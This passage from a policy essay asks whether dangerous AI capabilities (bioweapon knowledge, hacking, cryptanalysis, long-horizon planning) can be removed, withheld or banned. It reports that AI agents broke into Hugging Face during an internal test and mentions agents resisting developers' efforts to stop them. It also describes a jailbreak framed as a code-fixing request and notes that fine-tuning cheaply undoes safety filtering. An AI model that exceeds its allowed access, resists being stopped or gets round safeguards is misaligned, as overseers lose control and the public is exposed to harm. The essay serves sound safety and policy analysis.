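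The risk of cheating is a more serious objection. A country that secretly trained a much more capable AI model might gain a large military and economic advantage, and could use the model for months before anyone else knew. Secretly building a better airliner in the 1970s would have won a few dozen sales, and everyone would have seen the aircraft as soon as it flew. Each government would therefore want strong proof that the other had stopped AI development, but neither is likely to readily let inspectors into its military data centres.

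A treaty would also have to deal with countries that refused to join. The United States and China could cut off those countries' supply of chips, which might be enough for years. If it wasn't, MIRI's draft treaty would let members use sabotage and even military force to stop a dangerous project. A government would risk war for this only if it believed the project threatened its survival. MIRI admits that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist. Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, but Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

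## Can a dangerous AI capability be given up without losing the useful ones?

A treaty that limits all large training runs would also stop models that could help doctors, programmers and scientists. Governments would probably find it easier to give up only the dangerous abilities. They could give up supersonic passenger flight on its own because Concorde was a separate machine, so retiring it didn't affect other aircraft. An AI model's abilities share one set of weights, so a developer has to find a way to separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

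A developer can try to remove a capability, so that the model cannot do the task for anyone. The developer can instead withhold the capability by keeping a model that has it and choosing who may use it. Governments can also forbid a capability by making it illegal to build or use.

The overland ban prohibited one use of an aircraft that could still fly at Mach 2. Air forces kept supersonic aircraft that the public cannot fly in, which looks like withholding a capability. The end of supersonic airliners most resembles removal, because airlines now fly aircraft that cannot cruise faster than sound. Nobody has to trust the pilots to obey a speed limit, and restoring the service would be slow and expensive. Removal would work as well for AI only if developers could take out one ability without damaging the others, and if other people could not easily put it back.

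### Biology: leaving knowledge out of a model

Developers usually deal with dangerous biology after a model has learned it, by training the model to refuse certain questions or adding a second program that blocks certain answers. The knowledge stays in the weights, where a jailbreak may still reach it. Some researchers have tried "unlearning", which means adjusting a trained model's weights until it does badly on a chosen subject. But a model does not store a subject in one place. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on selected examples.

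Data filtering removes hazardous text from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They searched every document for terms common in writing about risky biology and flagged fewer than 10% of them. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document. A milder one used a small language model to review the flagged documents from the last phase of training, and kept nearly half of them.

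The researchers then tested the models on harmless facts related to biological weapons. Picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

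Filtering was also much harder to undo than the alternatives. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, the filtered ones withstood more than ten times as much training as models with the best safeguards added after the initial training. Those safeguards failed quickly even when the fine-tuning text had nothing to do with biology, so a company adapting such a model for a harmless purpose could remove the protection by accident.

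A filtered model could still answer a question if the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. This is less worrying when anyone could find and read the same passage, though a model might explain it to someone who would not otherwise understand it. No defence they tried worked against fine-tuning combined with helpful passages.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual words and parts of words, because a harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences. Their models were too small to be dangerous, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping the rest of biology. The largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models,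 which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than these.

These results suggest that developers can separate even closely related subjects quite cleanly, but a hospital would have little use for a model that knew no medicine. Removing only the biology most relevant to weapons would take away fewer useful abilities, but some of the same knowledge is used to make vaccines.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to reduce that cost. They add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and train it so that text about virology, for example, mostly changes the virology module. The developer can later switch that module off for the general public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. This worked nearly as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and a single training run could replace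 five separate ones. The method combines removal with withholding, because the public gets a model without the knowledge while the developer keeps one that has it.

### Can someone put the knowledge back?

Evo 2 is an open-weight AI model that works with DNA instead of ordinary language. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that brief further training restored the model's ability to predict such sequences. However, predicting a sequence is much easier than designing a working virus, and nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so we don't know how much ability the omission removed.

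*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) compares pairs of protein models, one trained with viral proteins in its data and one without. The researchers, several of whom work at AISI, measured how well each model predicted the effects of mutations, and how much it improved as they made it larger. On viral proteins the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, but on other proteins they improved 99% as much. Filtering therefore removed much of the models' ability to make predictions about viral proteins while barely affecting the rest, although most of the measured loss came from a single family of viruses.

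Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing time and less than 0.5% as much data as the original training. The same researchers estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Converting a 747 to fly at Mach 2 would cost an airline far more.

These prices cover only the computing. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the main obstacle, since other researchers had spent more than $200,000 preparing the study's test questions and the related documents. That hope is reasonable for specialised text, but most protein sequences are already public. Restoring the ability also cost more in larger models, and the cost might become a serious obstacle for much larger ones.

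Filtering is therefore a strong safeguard for a model that stays on its developer's computers, where outsiders cannot train it further. For an open-weight model, it mainly stops people who lack the skill or data to undo it. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also restricting access to the most hazardous data. Their results partly support this, because the models did not become good at predicting one family of viruses just from learning about others.

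### Cybersecurity: the same search for defenders and attackers

Knowledge about biological weapons comes from a fairly small set of documents, but much of the ability to break into computers comes from knowing how programs work. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and the surest way to show that the flaw matters is to write an attack that uses it. Defenders and attackers could therefore give a model almost the same instructions. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak of Fable 5 was little more than a request to fix faulty code, and a model that could not fix faulty code would be much less useful to programmers.

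Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they isolated, but they isolated research papers about it and left ordinary computer code in the general training data. A much more capable model might learn to find security flaws from the code alone.

AI companies have therefore mostly restricted access to their models' strongest hacking abilities instead of removing them. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a limited group. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

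The argument for doing this is that it gives defenders time to repair their systems. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. The signatories expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They call this period "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The signatories sell some of the tools they recommend, but AISI makes the same argument about the months before open-weight models catch up.

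That lag also limits how long withholding a capability can work. Once an open-weight model has a similar ability, the original developer's list of trusted users no longer protects anyone. Until then, the protection depends on who is on the list. A small hospital may need help more than a large bank, but the bank is probably easier to vet and more likely to have staff who can use the model.

Withholding a model also does not restrict the developer's own use of it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test, so restrictions on customers would not have stopped them. Developers would reduce this risk if they could remove hacking ability from most of the models they use internally, but they would then have weaker tools for checking their own software.

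### Cryptography: should companies stop looking for weaknesses?

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data private and to prove who sent it. Many systems rely on a problem that everyone believes is too hard to solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the factors of a very large number. Cryptographers test that belief by trying to break the system. In July 2026, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers had used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

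Some cryptographers welcomed this. The world is already replacing older systems with "post-quantum" ones, which should resist attack by future quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because AI could expose bad designs before everyone depends on them.

The companies' unpublished findings were more alarming. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was frightened, and the administration asked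 the companies to pause.

VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering permanent restrictions. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any important findings first. It was unclear whether these would be legal requirements.

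On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum systems. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these were not an immediate threat and did not affect the official US post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement does not mention a pause. The companies defended testing models for this ability, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

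The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a dangerous discovery, but objects to slowing down discovery itself. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but other cryptographers make similar arguments.

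The NSA's main worry seems to be theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and build on it. Theft would be especially serious because defenders cannot respond quickly. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, but replacing a cryptographic system means changing every program and device that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, do not expect to finish replacing their own systems until the first half of 2027.

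Much depends on how soon someone else finds the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate also holds for code-breaking and Chinese researchers are working on the problem, they may already have made up about two-thirds of the gap. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters the NSA's effort was bound to fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The US government tried something similar in the 1990s, when it sought and ultimately failed to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs.

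Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do such research and who sees the results.

Goldwasser's argument is strongest for research into whether a widely used system is weak, because the government could not have issued its warning without that research. The NSA has a better case for stopping companies from turning a known weakness into a working attack. A working attack would add little to the warning but would be much more valuable to a thief.

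Requiring security clearances could shut some experts out of their own work, because American AI companies employ people from many countries. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running it, but that subtler results still need human experts to check them. A rule that excluded many of those experts would make it harder to tell whether an AI model had found a real weakness.

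Even if every company complies with the NSA's request, their models will still be able to break codes, because code-breaking draws on the same skill as other advanced mathematics, which nobody is proposing to give up. The request resembles the overland ban in that it restricts how companies use a machine without changing the machine. But it would be much harder to enforce, because a company could look for weaknesses in a cipher without anyone outside noticing.

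### When the useful ability is the dangerous one

Long-horizon planning is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, over hours or days, and recover from mistakes. An AI agent needs it to rewrite a large program without constant supervision, and would also need it to run a long cyberattack or to keep working towards a goal after its developers had tried to stop it.

No one knows how to filter out the ability to plan. Filtering and separate modules both require someone to label the text that teaches it, and a model can learn something about planning from almost any novel, repair manual or piece of software. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Planning is a skill, not a tendency, but models also learn it from all kinds of text. If a developer did remove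 it, the model would lose much of what customers pay for.

Companies could partly withhold planning ability by making an agent stop for human approval after a certain time or before certain actions. This is a limit on use, like a speed limit, and it is probably worth having. But each stop makes the agent less useful, and companies would face pressure to allow longer runs as their competitors did.

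AI research is an even harder case. An AI system that can improve AI systems could make models safer, cheaper or better at medicine. It could also speed up development so much that people wouldn't have time to test each model before the next one arrived. Withholding this ability from the public would do little to reduce that danger, because the developers have the most use for it. A government could forbid AI systems from doing AI research without human direction, but it would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, and an agent that makes a company's software run faster may be doing both.
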